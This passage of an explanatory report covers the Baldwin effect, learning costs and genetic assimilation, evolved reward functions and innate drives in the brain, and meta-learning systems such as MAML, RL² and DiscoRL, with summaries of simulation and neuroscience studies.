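Learning can also slow the evolution of the genes behind a skill. If every animal ends up equally competent, selection cannot favour those that were nearly competent at birth over those that had to learn the whole skill. Baldwin saw part of this problem. In his example, the species might go indefinitely without evolving an instinctive grip, since animals that learned the grip would survive just as well without the instinct.

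Keesing and Stork tested this with populations of 200 neural networks that had to recognise images of the first five letters of the alphabet (Keesing and Stork, 1990, *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*). Each network had a 490-bit genome that specified its starting weights. The network then trained on the letters, and its fitness was the number it recognised afterwards. Parents passed on their genomes, with mutation and reshuffling, but not the weights they had learned.

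They explain the result with two imaginary networks. At birth, network A recognises one letter and network B recognises two, so selection without learning favours B. But A's starting weights are closer to a full solution, so after some practice A recognises four letters while B still recognises two, and selection favours A. With enough further practice, both recognise all five and selection favours neither.

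In the simulations, populations whose networks each practised 20 times evolved better performance at birth over 100 generations than populations that never practised. When networks practised 500 times, they all became perfect, and the genomes improved most slowly of all. The best results came when each network practised a random number of times between 0 and 40. Networks that happened to get little practice did badly unless they had good starting weights, so selection continued to improve the genomes. The same could happen in nature when animals need a skill before they have had much chance to practise it.

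Mayley explains the role of learning costs with a simple formula. Suppose an animal is born with behaviour I and learns behaviour J. Its fitness is

F = f(J) − C(I, J)

where f(J) is the fitness of an animal born with J, and C(I, J) is the cost of getting from I to J. The cost includes the energy used in learning, the time spent performing badly and the harm done by mistakes. If J is worth 10 and one animal loses 3 in learning it while another loses 1, their fitnesses are 7 and 9, and selection favours the animal that started closer to J. If learning costs nothing, both have a fitness of 10.

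At first, the benefits of learning favour animals that can learn J at all. Once they all can, animals with less to learn have an advantage because learning also has drawbacks. The same drawbacks that can make a fixed response better than learning therefore also drive genetic assimilation. In Hinton and Nowlan's model, each guess lowers fitness by 0.019 units, so learning lowers fitness very little once only a few switches are left to learn.

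Mayley also distinguishes two ways of scoring a learner. In nature, an animal's survival depends on its performance throughout its life, including its early mistakes. Many computer experiments test a network only after it has finished training, so most of the drawbacks of learning don't affect its score. This difference matters for interpreting the two recent studies below.

### Evolved networks that learn quickly but start badly

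In experiments published in August 2026, Midler and Vazquez trained networks by gradient descent, starting from inherited weights, and then tested them. The best three in each generation became parents, so selection acted on performance after training. But the parents passed on the weights they had started with, plus small random changes.

In the first task, a network had to balance a pole by pushing the platform under it. A score of 1,000 meant that the pole stayed up for the whole test. Gradient descent and selection each reached 1,000 on their own. After 2,000 generations of the combined method, the evolved networks averaged 5.3 before training, no better than the 6.9 of untrained networks. Their pushes still agreed with those of the successful networks more often than chance would predict, which Midler and Vazquez interpret as a sign of hidden learning.

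The speed of learning was measured on a different task, in which a network had to associate items with their properties, such as that a canary can fly. Over 4,000 generations of selection, performance before training stayed flat or got worse. But the training needed to reach more than 99% accuracy fell from 1,597 epochs (passes through the data) to 148, making learning about eleven times faster.

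The editors at *eLife*, which published the paper alongside its reviews, called it useful but said it provides "incomplete evidence". One reviewer asked how much of the improvement, if any, was due to selection, and wanted a comparison with a simpler procedure. The other said that the method closely resembles earlier work, including Keesing and Stork's, and that the results probably depend on the amount of training per generation. In the second task, each generation trained for 100 epochs, only slightly less than the evolved networks needed.

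Some of the speed-up in the second task may also have come from larger starting weights, which can make a small network learn faster whether or not selection chose them. The starting weights began between −0.1 and 0.1, and each generation added random changes with a standard deviation of 0.01. Without selection, 4,000 such changes would add up to a standard deviation of about 0.63. A better control would repeat the experiment with randomly chosen parents to show how much of the speed-up came from this growth in the weights.

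The networks also evolved on the same items and properties that they later had to learn. The result therefore gives some evidence that selection can produce a quick learner of one task, but little about whether those networks would learn something new more quickly. Mery and Kawecki's flies, by contrast, also learned better with fruits that their ancestors had never encountered during selection.

### A learner that made innate skill unnecessary

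Le (2026), in *Relocating Nonlinearity*, studied what happens when selection can rely on a capable learner. Le used genetic programming, which evolves formulas by recombining and mutating them. Normally a formula's output is the answer, but here a separate learning program learned to convert each formula's output into the answer. This program started afresh for every formula in every generation, so formulas inherited nothing that the program had learned.

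In one task, each of four inputs was +1 or −1, and the goal was to decide whether the number of −1s was even or odd. A formula can solve this alone by multiplying the inputs, but with a good learner it only has to add them. The sum is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, and the correct answer alternates between even and odd along that list. The sum by itself is a poor answer, but the learner can memorise the correct answer for each of the five values.

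With a learner called a random forest, which combines many simple decision rules, the best formula's accuracy after learning rose from 71% to 100% over 100 generations. Its accuracy without the learner fell from 71% to 39%, which is worse than guessing. Selection did not reward formulas for being accurate on their own, so they lost that accuracy and came to rely on the learner.

Le tested 63 combinations of problem and method. Innate performance caught up with learned performance in only four, and three of those had no separate learner, so there was no gap to close. Genetic assimilation therefore occurred in only one of the 54 combinations that had a separate learner. In 44 of the 63, the gap between innate and learned performance widened.

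Assimilation was sometimes more common with a more powerful learner. On the easiest problem, formulas became fully correct on their own in 27% of runs with a random forest, but in only 3% with a simple linear learner. A linear learner can reverse the sign of a formula's output, so a formula that is always wrong is as useful to it as one that is always right. Le concludes that assimilation depends on how many different formulas a learner can turn into the same answer, because selection does not favour any of them over the others.

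Using the learner did not lower a formula's fitness, which depended only on the final result. Mayley's argument predicts little genetic assimilation under these conditions, and Le found very little. The results would be more relevant to animals if the formulas lost fitness for every example the learner needed.

### When selection favours innate skill

A simple calculation combines the cost of learning with the risk that circumstances will change. Suppose a gene variant gives an animal at birth a behaviour that others have to learn. Let C be the fitness that the animal saves by not having to learn, and let r be the probability that the inborn behaviour is right for the conditions it meets. When the behaviour is wrong, the animal loses D compared with one that learns. The variant has an advantage on average if

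rC > (1 − r)D

If learning reduces fitness by 1% and a wrong instinct reduces it by 20%, selection favours the instinct over learning only when the instinctive behaviour is right in more than 95% of lives. The instinct has no advantage if learning doesn't reduce fitness, however reliable the environment is. If the behaviour is always right, selection can favour the instinct even when learning reduces fitness only slightly, provided that the population is large enough for selection to overcome drift.

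The oldfield mouse's escape tunnel probably meets these conditions, because the need for it rarely changes and learning that need through encounters with snakes could be fatal. The tunnel also seems to have required few genetic changes, since the mouse's relatives already had the digging movements. In Mery and Kawecki's alternating experiment, by contrast, any fixed choice of fruit was wrong half the time, and selection improved learning.

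Selection can also favour better learning when the right behaviour never changes, if an innate version of it is too hard to evolve. Mayley uses English as an example. Even if everyone had always spoken the same English, it is hard to imagine a genome specifying it at birth, and much easier to imagine one that gives children a tendency to acquire a structured language.

Many skills will probably end up partly innate. As the parts that are slow or dangerous to learn become innate, the remaining learning becomes quicker and safer, and selection for making it innate weakens. Learning from others also weakens this selection, because a young animal that can copy its parents avoids many of the mistakes it would make alone. Baldwin called this kind of learning social heredity, and recognised that it could preserve useful behaviours that never become innate.

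## What the genome gives the learner: drives, rewards and predispositions

Hinton and Nowlan's model assumed that an organism could recognise success. In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) argue that no animal can acquire this ability entirely by learning. To learn a standard for judging actions, an animal needs an earlier standard to guide that learning, so its first standard must be innate.

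Baldwin passed over this problem by treating "pleasure-giving" and "beneficial" as the same thing. Selection had to produce animals that feel pleasure in roughly the right circumstances, because pleasure is not a physical property of warmth or food.

### What can be innate besides behaviour

A genome can influence what an animal learns in several ways without specifying the finished behaviour:

- Through the body and its senses. Honeybees see ultraviolet light, so they can learn flower markings that people cannot see.
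- Through the layout of the brain. In fruit flies, odour signals go both to the mushroom body, which learns what a smell predicts, and to the lateral horn, which handles innate responses.
- Through the rules of learning. A young songbird practises against its memory of an older bird's song, and its dopamine neurons signal whether each note came closer. When it sings to a mate, its brain suppresses these error signals, so courtship doesn't alter the song.
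- Through timing. Chicks learn whom to follow during a sensitive period soon after hatching.
- Through attention. Newborn babies look towards faces before they have had much chance to learn what a face is.
- Through rewards. Monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window.

In filial imprinting, a newly hatched chick approaches a conspicuous moving object, follows it, and soon prefers it to anything else. On a farm the object is usually the hen, but in a laboratory it can be a rotating box. Goslings that Konrad Lorenz reared by hand followed him. The sensitive period for imprinting normally lasts a few days at most. Learning helps to end it, because a chick attached to one object starts to avoid unfamiliar ones.

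Chicks also have a bias about what to follow. In the 1980s Gabriel Horn's group at Cambridge found that chicks that had never seen a hen could develop a preference for a stuffed one over a box, mainly because of its head and neck. Damage to one part of the forebrain impaired chicks' learned preference for a particular object but spared the general bias. The bias directs a chick's attention to roughly the right thing, and the chick then learns to recognise its own mother.

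### Choosing a reward function

In reinforcement learning, the reward function is the rule that scores outcomes. Engineers usually write it to describe the task. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, instead asked which reward function selection would favour, given a particular learner and the environments it might be born into. The best one is the r that maximises

Eₑ[ F( h(r, e) ) ]

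Here h(r, e) is the whole history of an agent that learns from reward function r in environment e. The fitness F and the average Eₑ are the same as in the nested problem at the start of the report, but the reward function is now the only part of the genome that can change.

One candidate for r is fitness itself, which would reward the agent exactly when its fitness rises. The best reward function must therefore do at least as well as fitness, and it can do better.

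In one example, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Each meal adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. The locations of food and water change from one life to the next, so the agent has to learn where to go. It learns by gradually estimating how much future reward follows each action in each situation.

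The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a value to every combination of hunger and thirst. This was the best:

| State of the agent | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Just fed, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Just fed, not thirsty | 0.5 |

Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, although thirst does not directly affect fitness. An agent rewarded only for eating can learn to drink, but the reward arrives after it has walked to the food and eaten, so it needs many repetitions to connect the meal with the earlier drink. If the agent is also penalised for thirst, drinking improves its reward immediately.

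The size of the thirst penalty matters. The best reward function penalises a hungry agent by 0.04 for each step it is thirsty. A drink prevents thirst for about ten steps on average, so it saves roughly 0.4, a little less than the 0.51 that a meal adds for an agent that is not thirsty. If the penalty were ten times larger, a drink would be worth about eight meals. Singh and colleagues found that some reward functions kept agents free of thirst for much longer, but those agents ate too little.

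A reward for fitness alone would be sufficient if the learner had enough time in a stable environment and a learning method that eventually finds the best behaviour. So the thirst penalty helps partly because life is short. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes a case in which the learner has a more basic limitation than a short life.

A simulated bird searches three dead-end corridors for a worm that stays hidden until the bird reaches it. Each time the bird eats, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. But the bird plans as if its current observations included everything relevant, so it keeps expecting food where it found food before. When rewarded only for eating, it averaged 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, compared with 60.5 for a bird that moved at random.

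The average was 408.7 with the best reward function, which gave eating a weight of 0.147 and novelty a weight of 0.989. Novelty was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. An action repeated immediately scores 0, and one last taken ten steps ago scores 0.9. The bird still has the wrong idea about where worms appear, but the reward for novelty keeps it searching.

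A third experiment produced something like play. Agents lived for 20,000 steps near two boxes that contained no food for the first 10,000. The best reward function made a half-open box slightly less unpleasant for a hungry agent than the alternatives (−0.01 against −0.05). Agents therefore learned to open boxes for no immediate benefit, and could eat the food as soon as it appeared. Something similar may explain why monkeys work for hours on mechanical puzzles without a food reward.

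The researchers searched through a prepared list of reward functions and included the novelty term because they expected it to help, so these experiments don't show that natural selection would find such rewards.

### Simulations that evolve their rewards

In 1991, Ackley and Littman developed a simulation in which agents' evaluations of their situation could evolve (*Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, 1992). The agents lived on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. Each agent inherited two small neural networks. The action network chose the agent's movements, and its weights changed through learning. The evaluation network scored how good the current situation was, and its weights stayed fixed for life.

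If that score rose after a move, the agent became more likely to repeat the move in similar circumstances, and if the score fell, the agent became less likely to repeat it. An agent that inherited a tendency to score nearby plants highly could therefore learn to approach them, even if it began by moving the wrong way.

Ackley and Littman reported that populations with both learning and evolution outlived the others, but they gave few of their settings and no statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the simulation and ran each version 4,000 times. They also tried replacing the networks with short lists of adjustable if-then rules. The table gives the average number of steps before the whole population died, with runs stopped at 2,000:

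| What the agents could do | Neural networks | Rule lists |
|---|---|---|
| Evolve and learn | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learn only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolve only | 837 | 1,013 |

Combining evolution and learning worked best with both designs, but it lengthened survival over learning alone by only 6% with neural networks and 11% with rule lists. Networks that could only evolve did worse than agents that moved at random, which lasted 864 steps. Stopping at 2,000 steps may have given selection too little time. The comparison also can't isolate the value of inherited evaluations, because agents that combined evolution and learning also inherited starting weights for their actions.

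Batali and Grundy had a different objection to the original design. Its evaluation networks received the agent's health and energy as inputs, and these largely determined which agents died or reproduced, so a good evaluation was easy to evolve. They tested agents whose inputs revealed less plainly what mattered for fitness. In some simulated worlds, these agents still evolved fairly accurate evaluations. The evaluations were also systematically distorted, and the distortions often improved behaviour, much as the penalty for thirst did.

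A more recent simulation, *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024), has no explicit fitness score. Its agents inherit their parent's reward function with mutations and learn from it throughout life. They have to maintain their energy to survive and have more children. Positive rewards for food evolved under these conditions.

Maass, Janzen and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Afferent Architectures*, evolved a warning signal closer to pain. They simulated a bricklayer's knee over a working life. The learner chose how hard to work, but could not observe the accumulated damage directly. Instead, it observed a warning between 0 and 1, which was the weighted average of the responses of 64 artificial sensors. Each sensor responded to some mixture of stress, strain and shear, and responded more strongly when the load persisted. The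 learner's reward fell as the warning rose.

Selection acted on the sensors and scored them only after the learner had trained with them. Average task performance was 0.166 with evolved sensors, 0.012 with hand-designed ones and −0.024 with no warning signal, even though the learner without warnings still received feedback about actual damage. As the simulated knee aged from 20 to 80, the preferred work intensity fell from 0.642 to 0.528, a drop of 18% (the paper's conclusion gives 23%).

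This is fair evidence that selection can produce a useful warning signal without specifying how to respond to it. It is weaker evidence about real pain, because the learner had only one thing to decide and Maass and colleagues have not compared its behaviour with people's.

### A learning subsystem and a steering subsystem

If rewards are innate and most skills are learned, one part of the brain might supply the rewards while another learns the skills. Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who traces human goals to circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, divides the brain this way in *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering* (last revised January 2026).

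The learning subsystem in Byrnes's model makes up over 90% of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum, amygdala and striatum (a deep region that helps select actions). Byrnes claims that these parts learn "from scratch", meaning that their outputs are useless at first and become useful only through learning within a lifetime. The steering subsystem is the rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It runs innate reactions and sends the learning subsystem rewards and other training signals.

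On this view, a squirrel learns to bury nuts and a person learns to seek status largely because their steering subsystems reward different things. Their learning subsystems may work in much the same way.

The steering subsystem also needs its own senses. A dark shape expanding above a mouse is often a bird diving at it. The mouse's visual cortex might learn to recognise this pattern, but evolution can't rely on any particular cortical neurons to represent it. A separate visual area in the brainstem, the superior colliculus, can detect the shape with innate wiring and trigger an escape before the mouse has learned anything about birds.

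This resembles the old "triune brain" theory, in which newer mammalian layers sit on top of a primitive reptilian brain, but Byrnes rejects that theory's account of how the brain evolved. The earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems, and even insects have something similar.

In the magazine Asterisk, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone defends a similar division but puts more emphasis on the variety of training signals. A reward for reproducing would come far too late to teach a young animal anything, so the steering subsystem has to reward intermediate achievements such as keeping warm, exploring and bonding with others. A brain can also send different reward signals to different areas. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body and could train each to predict something different.

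### Evidence from cell types

Recent maps of the mouse brain, which classify neurons by which genes are active in them, show the greatest diversity of cell types below the cortex, including in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Many researchers had expected the cortex to be especially diverse, with one estimate of about 1,000 cell types. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) argues that Byrnes's division would predict the greater diversity in the deeper regions.

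A general-purpose learner can grow by adding copies of the same circuit, so a larger cortex needs more neurons but few new types. Innate reactions each need different machinery. Swallowing, for example, requires dozens of muscles to contract in sequence and in coordination with breathing. Chen and Macosko report that in learning regions the number of cell types rises more slowly than the number of neurons, while in steering regions it rises faster.

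In rodents, stimulating particular groups of these cells can cause thirst, itching, nausea or behaviour like that of a socially isolated animal. This directly supports the idea that innate drives have dedicated circuits.

Cell diversity is weaker evidence about how the cortex starts out. The hypothalamus and brainstem regulate hormones, breathing and body temperature, so they would probably need many cell types under any theory. Two cortical neurons of the same type can also have very different connections, and counting cell types would miss any useful information in that wiring. The thalamus works closely with the cortex but is among the diverse regions, so the divide between regions with many cell types and regions with few does not neatly separate the parts of the brain that learn from the rest.

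### How blank the cortex is at birth

Part of the dispute over "learning from scratch" is about what the phrase means. Byrnes accepts that genes specify the learning rules and large-scale layout of the cortex, but he would still say that the cortex learns from scratch. He would say the same of an artificial network designed for images, which has a good deal of built-in structure before training, although its weights start out random.

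Some evidence suggests that cortical wiring is useful earlier than this account implies. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that neurons in the visual cortex of kittens with no visual experience already responded to edges at particular angles. Young rats form place-cell maps on their first outing, which suggests that the hippocampus is also well prepared to map space.

But early competence does not have to come from genetically specified connections. Before a young mammal's eyes open, waves of spontaneous activity cross its retina and could train the visual cortex. In ferrets, Mriganka Sur's group redirected nerve fibres from the eyes towards the brain's hearing pathway, and the auditory cortex developed responses to the angles of edges. This is hard to explain if genes fix the function of each cortical area in detail.

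Neuroscientists still disagree about how much useful information the local connections contain before any activity has trained them. The ferret experiment suggests that the cortex is flexible, but it tested a fairly basic visual function and does not show that every part of the cortex can learn every task equally well. Many neuroscientists think that cortical areas have important innate specialisations.

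### Why genes might be unable to make people fear death

If the cortex learns its own concepts, innate drives may have no direct way to respond to them. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that genes could not directly make people afraid of death. His argument has four steps:

1. People learn the concept of death and store it somewhere in the brain.
2. The exact neurons that represent it differ between people and are unpredictable before learning.
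3. To attach fear directly to the concept, genes would have to build a circuit that responds to those neurons.
4. Genes can't specify such a circuit in advance, because they can't specify which neurons it should connect to.

Turner compared this with trying to find a neural network's concept of a tree using a program written before the network was trained. He applied the same reasoning to thoughts about cheating on a partner or about another person's status. The reasoning does not apply to simple sights, sounds and smells, because genes can connect an innate detector to nerve fibres from the eyes, ears or nose.

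The second step is the most open to challenge. Brains are not arranged at random, and people might store a common concept in similar enough places for an innate circuit to find it. Turner replied that people blind from birth have very differently organised brains and still come to care about other people. This shows that caring doesn't require the location typical of sighted people, but not that sighted brains make no use of it. He initially put the chance that evolution had found such a workaround for thoughts about people at under 4%. (Over the following weeks he raised his estimate for mental events of this kind to about 8%, then lowered it to 3%.)

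Even if the second step is right, the conclusion applies only to direct connections. Innate influences on learning could still reliably lead people to fear death.

### How a crude detector can train a better one

An innate circuit does not need to be wired to a concept in advance if the brain can learn the connection. Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem contains circuits called Thought Assessors, each of which learns to predict one signal from the steering subsystem. Each starts with inputs from many neurons, then strengthens the connections that help it predict the signal and weakens the others.

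Suppose an innate circuit produces alarm in response to pain or choking. A Thought Assessor could learn which sights usually come before that alarm, and later which ideas do. Once a child understands death, thinking about it could activate many of the same predictors. The child would then fear death even though no gene had specified where the brain would store the concept.

Marblestone uses laughter as an example. Innate circuits may trigger laughter when an animal detects mild danger but is basically safe, as when someone tickles it. A Thought Assessor that learns to predict this response could eventually react to jokes and awkward conversations.

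Simple detectors can also build on one another. Marblestone describes a 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, in which an infant starts with an innate detector for one object moving another. The object causing the movement is often a hand, so the infant can use this detector to learn to recognise hands. People usually look at what their hands are doing, so an infant who recognises hands and has an innate interest in faces can then learn to follow another person's gaze.

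In imprinting, a crude preference can lead a gosling to form a detailed memory of its mother, but the same preference led Lorenz's goslings to follow him. The main weakness of this method is that it works well only if the preference usually picks out the right thing while the animal is learning.

Innate circuits can also use signals from the body. Animals regulated hunger, temperature and mating long before any of them had a large cortex. A learned idea can gain emotional force by predicting changes in these older systems, so genes don't have to attach a drive to each idea.

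Byrnes's account is still a hypothesis. Marblestone acknowledges that the anatomy and algorithms need much more work. Testing the details would require better maps of the brain. The general principle has more support than the claim that people have hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors.

### Miller's objection and the heritability of values

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks Turner's argument would rule out far too much. Spines and retinas evolved because genes vary and the variants that build slightly better organs spread. This process does not require genes to have any access to the finished organ. Miller sees no reason why it could not also produce complex innate motives, and points to decades of research on inherited animal behaviour.

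Oldfield mice inherit the tendency to dig escape tunnels. Anyone who concludes from Turner's argument that genes can supply only a few vague drives has to explain such cases.

Miller's objection works against a broad claim about innate behaviour, but much less well against Turner's narrower claim about learned concepts. A retina develops in the same place in every mouse, and digging doesn't obviously require a learned concept of escape. Selection can refine a circuit only if a mutation has similar effects in many individuals. If the neurons for a concept are in different places in every brain, a mutation that happens to connect fear to the right neurons in a parent won't do so in the parent's offspring.

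Miller also cites the heritability of values. Genetic differences help explain why people differ in political attitudes and other values, and they affect the structure of the whole brain, including the cortex. The influence of genes on behavioural traits also tends to increase as children grow up. Miller argues that this influence should decline with age if genes supplied only simple drives before birth and experience shaped everything else.

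Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that is associated with genetic differences. It does not measure how those genes affect the trait. Most people's genes lead them to develop ten fingers, but much of the variation in finger number comes from accidents, so this very innate trait can have low heritability.

A learned value can also be highly heritable. Imagine that people inherit different levels of sensitivity to other people's approval, r, and that their attachment to some custom is

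V = a r + x

where x is the effect of all their other experiences and a is how much the inherited sensitivity has influenced what they have learned. If r and x vary independently and each has a variance of 1, heritability is a²/(a² + 1). With a at 0.5 in childhood, it is 20%. If years of choosing friends and activities raise a to 1.5, it reaches 69%, although no gene refers to the custom.

Byrnes explains the rise with age in a similar way. A child with an innate inclination towards some political idea may not have encountered it yet. By adulthood, the same person has met more people and read more, so they have had more chances to find the ideas that appeal to them.

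High heritability is therefore strong evidence against the view that upbringing alone determines people's values, but it can't show whether genes encode those values directly or influence them through inherited differences in rewards or learning. To find out, researchers would need to identify the circuit involved and what activates it. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and motivate the animals to seek company. If simple cues such as smell and touch are enough to control such circuits, a mouse could have an innate need for company without an innate concept of another mouse.

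## Artificial systems with an outer and an inner loop

Engineers have been building learners with an outer and an inner loop since the 1980s, an approach called meta-learning. Unlike biologists, they can check exactly what each loop changes and what is lost when a run of the inner loop ends.

In his 1987 diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that a handful of algorithms cannot capture learning, because different situations need different strategies. He applied genetic programming to itself, so that a second layer of evolution would improve the way the first layer evolves programs, a third would improve the second, and so on. Schmidhuber (2017) calls this the first concrete design for an AI that recursively improves itself.

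In the early 1990s he described a neural network that could, in principle, run and improve its own procedure for changing its weights. Other researchers began training one network to adjust the weights of another. Most later systems are less ambitious, with only two levels, and differ mainly in what the outer loop can change.

### Choosing the starting weights

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, use the outer loop to choose the weights from which a network starts learning. Their method, MAML, repeats four steps:

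1. Pick a batch of tasks, such as telling apart five unfamiliar letters.
2. For each task, start from the same weights θ and take one or a few steps of gradient descent on a handful of examples. This produces adapted weights θ′.
3. Measure the error of θ′ on fresh examples from the same task.
4. Change θ in the direction that reduces the total of these errors, and discard every θ′.

If ℓᵢ is the error on task i and α is the step size, one step of learning gives θ′ᵢ = θ − α∇ℓᵢ(θ), and the outer loop minimises the sum of ℓᵢ(θ′ᵢ).

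A network with a single weight θ shows how MAML differs from ordinary training. Suppose the error on task A is θ²/2, the error on task B is 5(θ − 10)²/2, and the step size α is 0.2. Ordinary training on both tasks settles on a compromise weight of 8.33. One further learning step from there solves B exactly, but for A it only moves the weight to 6.67, which leaves an error of 22. MAML chooses a starting weight of 0, which already solves A but gives an initial error of 250 on B. B's error curve is so steep that a single step then moves the weight from 0 to 10 and removes the error. A good starting point for learning can therefore perform badly before learning, as Midler and Vazquez also found in their evolved networks.

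To improve θ, the outer loop has to calculate how a small change in θ would alter θ′, which means passing gradients back through the inner loop's gradient step. In the example, increasing θ by 1 increases θ′ by 0.8 on task A and leaves it unchanged on task B. Finn and colleagues also tried a shortcut that skips this calculation and uses only the slope of the error at θ′. On a test with one example from each of five unfamiliar image categories, the full method got 48.7% right and the shortcut got 48.1%, while speeding up computation by about a third. A conventionally trained network, fine-tuned on the same examples, got 28.9%.

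MAML helps most when tasks demand contradictory behaviour. In one experiment, simulated animals had to run forwards in some tasks and backwards in others. The MAML network could adapt after a single gradient step, whereas ordinary pretraining on all the tasks was sometimes worse than starting from random weights.

### Learning without changing weights

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained recurrent networks, the kind that Lange and Sprekeler later used for their choice between a safe and an unknown arm. A recurrent network's activity at one step feeds into the next, and the inner loop consists entirely of changes in that activity. The network receives the current observation, its last action and reward, and a signal that shows whether an attempt has just ended.

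The network makes several attempts at the same problem, and its activity carries over from one attempt to the next. The activity then resets and a new problem begins. Reinforcement learning slowly adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over all the attempts at a problem. In a maze, for example, searching for the target on the first attempt increases the total reward if the network can go straight to it afterwards.

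Language models also adapt to their input while their weights stay fixed. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that RL² is a single network, so the division into two loops is partly theoretical.

Duan and colleagues tested it on slot-machine problems in which each arm paid 1 or 0 with its own fixed probability. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, the trained network earned 83.5 on average, slightly more than the 82.8 of the Gittins index, a method that mathematicians proved optimal for a closely related problem. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network earned less than the Gittins index, 438.9 compared with 463.7.

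The researchers then trained the same kind of network to imitate the choices of the Gittins index, and it performed as well as the index. The network was therefore capable of the better strategy, but the outer loop had failed to find it. An evolved brain's learning method may likewise be worse than its neurons would allow.

### Searching for the update rule

MAML relies on an update rule written by people, while RL² produces a learning method specific to one network. A third approach searches for a rule that can train many different networks. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) describes a rule that was found using only toy environments and then trained agents to play Atari video games reasonably well.

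DeepMind's later system, DiscoRL, appeared in *Nature* in 2025. The project's web page, *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), explains how it works. Each agent chooses actions and also makes some predictions that have no assigned meaning. A separate meta-network uses the agent's predictions and rewards to determine how the agent's weights should change. The meta-network starts out random, so at first the agents learn nothing useful from it.

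Many agents, each in its own environment, learn with the same meta-network as their learning rule. The outer loop estimates how well the updated agents perform, then calculates how to change the meta-network so that they would have done better. Gradients therefore pass back through the agents' weight updates. When an agent reaches the end of its allotted lifetime, a new one replaces it, but the meta-network continues to improve. The finished meta-network can train new agents in unfamiliar environments.

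The researchers first ran the search on 57 Atari games and obtained a rule called Disco57. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), it scored 13.86 on those games, more than any earlier hand-designed rule. The score is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. On the usual scale, 0 is the score for random play and 1 is a human tester's score.

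The search used these same games to find the rule, so results in other environments are better evidence that it works in general. Disco57 also performed well on ProcGen, a set of games with automatically generated levels, and on the complex dungeon game NetHack. A second search added ProcGen and a set of three-dimensional environments, for a total of 103, and produced an even stronger rule, Disco103. These results are good evidence that automated search can match or beat hand-designed learning rules, at least in games.

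### Testing and extending the discovered rules

Independent tests of Disco103 in 2026 gave more mixed results. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) compared it with DQN, a hand-designed algorithm, on six tasks. Disco103 did better on two Atari games, scoring 874 to 409 on Qbert and 441 to 389 on Seaquest, but worse on the other four tasks. The setting was unfavourable for Disco103, because the agents were small and trained for only 4 million steps, while DeepMind's Atari evaluation used much larger networks and 200 million steps.

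Part of Disco103's strength comes from the rule's internal memory, which changes as each agent learns. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) repeatedly erased this memory to test its effect. In Catch, a simple game about catching a falling object, the intact rule worked well when Luo multiplied all the rewards by factors from a thousandth to a thousand. With its memory erased, the rule worked only for factors from one to a thousand. The memory therefore helps the rule adjust to the size of the rewards.

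Luo also reversed the controls partway through training. When both methods stored the same amount of old experience, DQN recovered slightly better than Disco103. The large advantage Disco103 at first seemed to have depended on how much old experience DQN was still learning from. On a simplified version of Breakout, Disco103 recovered to a score of 8.8, while two other hand-designed algorithms reached 5.2 and 5.3.

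Gaspard also tried to discover a rule without using human-designed games. The training environments were 16 randomly generated neural networks that determined what happened after each action and how much reward it earned. The resulting rule outperformed the untrained one on all 26 games in the study but trailed DQN on most of them. This shows that the idea can work, but the rule came from a single run with far less computing than DiscoRL, so it is unclear how well the idea would work on a larger scale.

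Other searches produce rules as readable code. *OPTScientist* (2026) cites Lion, a practical method for training networks that came from a search over short programs. By contrast, it describes neural-network update rules as often compute-intensive to train, hard to interpret and sensitive to the tasks used to develop them. They can also need more memory to run, and *Celo2* (2026) reports an overhead of about five times for its own learned rule. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes how Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite programs, to find new algorithms for games with hidden information. These algorithms outperformed the best existing methods.

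*Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (Lin and Chen, 2026) uses a design closer to biology. Evolution changes which neurons connect to which, and the strengths of those connections change during a simulated life. In the simplest version, a connection strengthens when the neurons at both ends are active and a reward follows. No gradients pass from this learning back to evolution. On four control tasks, including balancing a pole, this method outperformed a standard evolutionary method in which connection strengths stay fixed during each life.

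| Design | Outer loop changes | Inner loop changes | Lost after each life | Gradients pass between loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | Starting weights | Copies of those weights | Adapted copies | Yes |
| RL² | Weights of a recurrent network | The network's activity | Activity | Yes |
| DiscoRL | Weights of the meta-network | Agents' weights | Trained agents | Yes |
| Lin and Chen's method | Network structure | Connection strengths | Learned strengths, except in the final winner | No |

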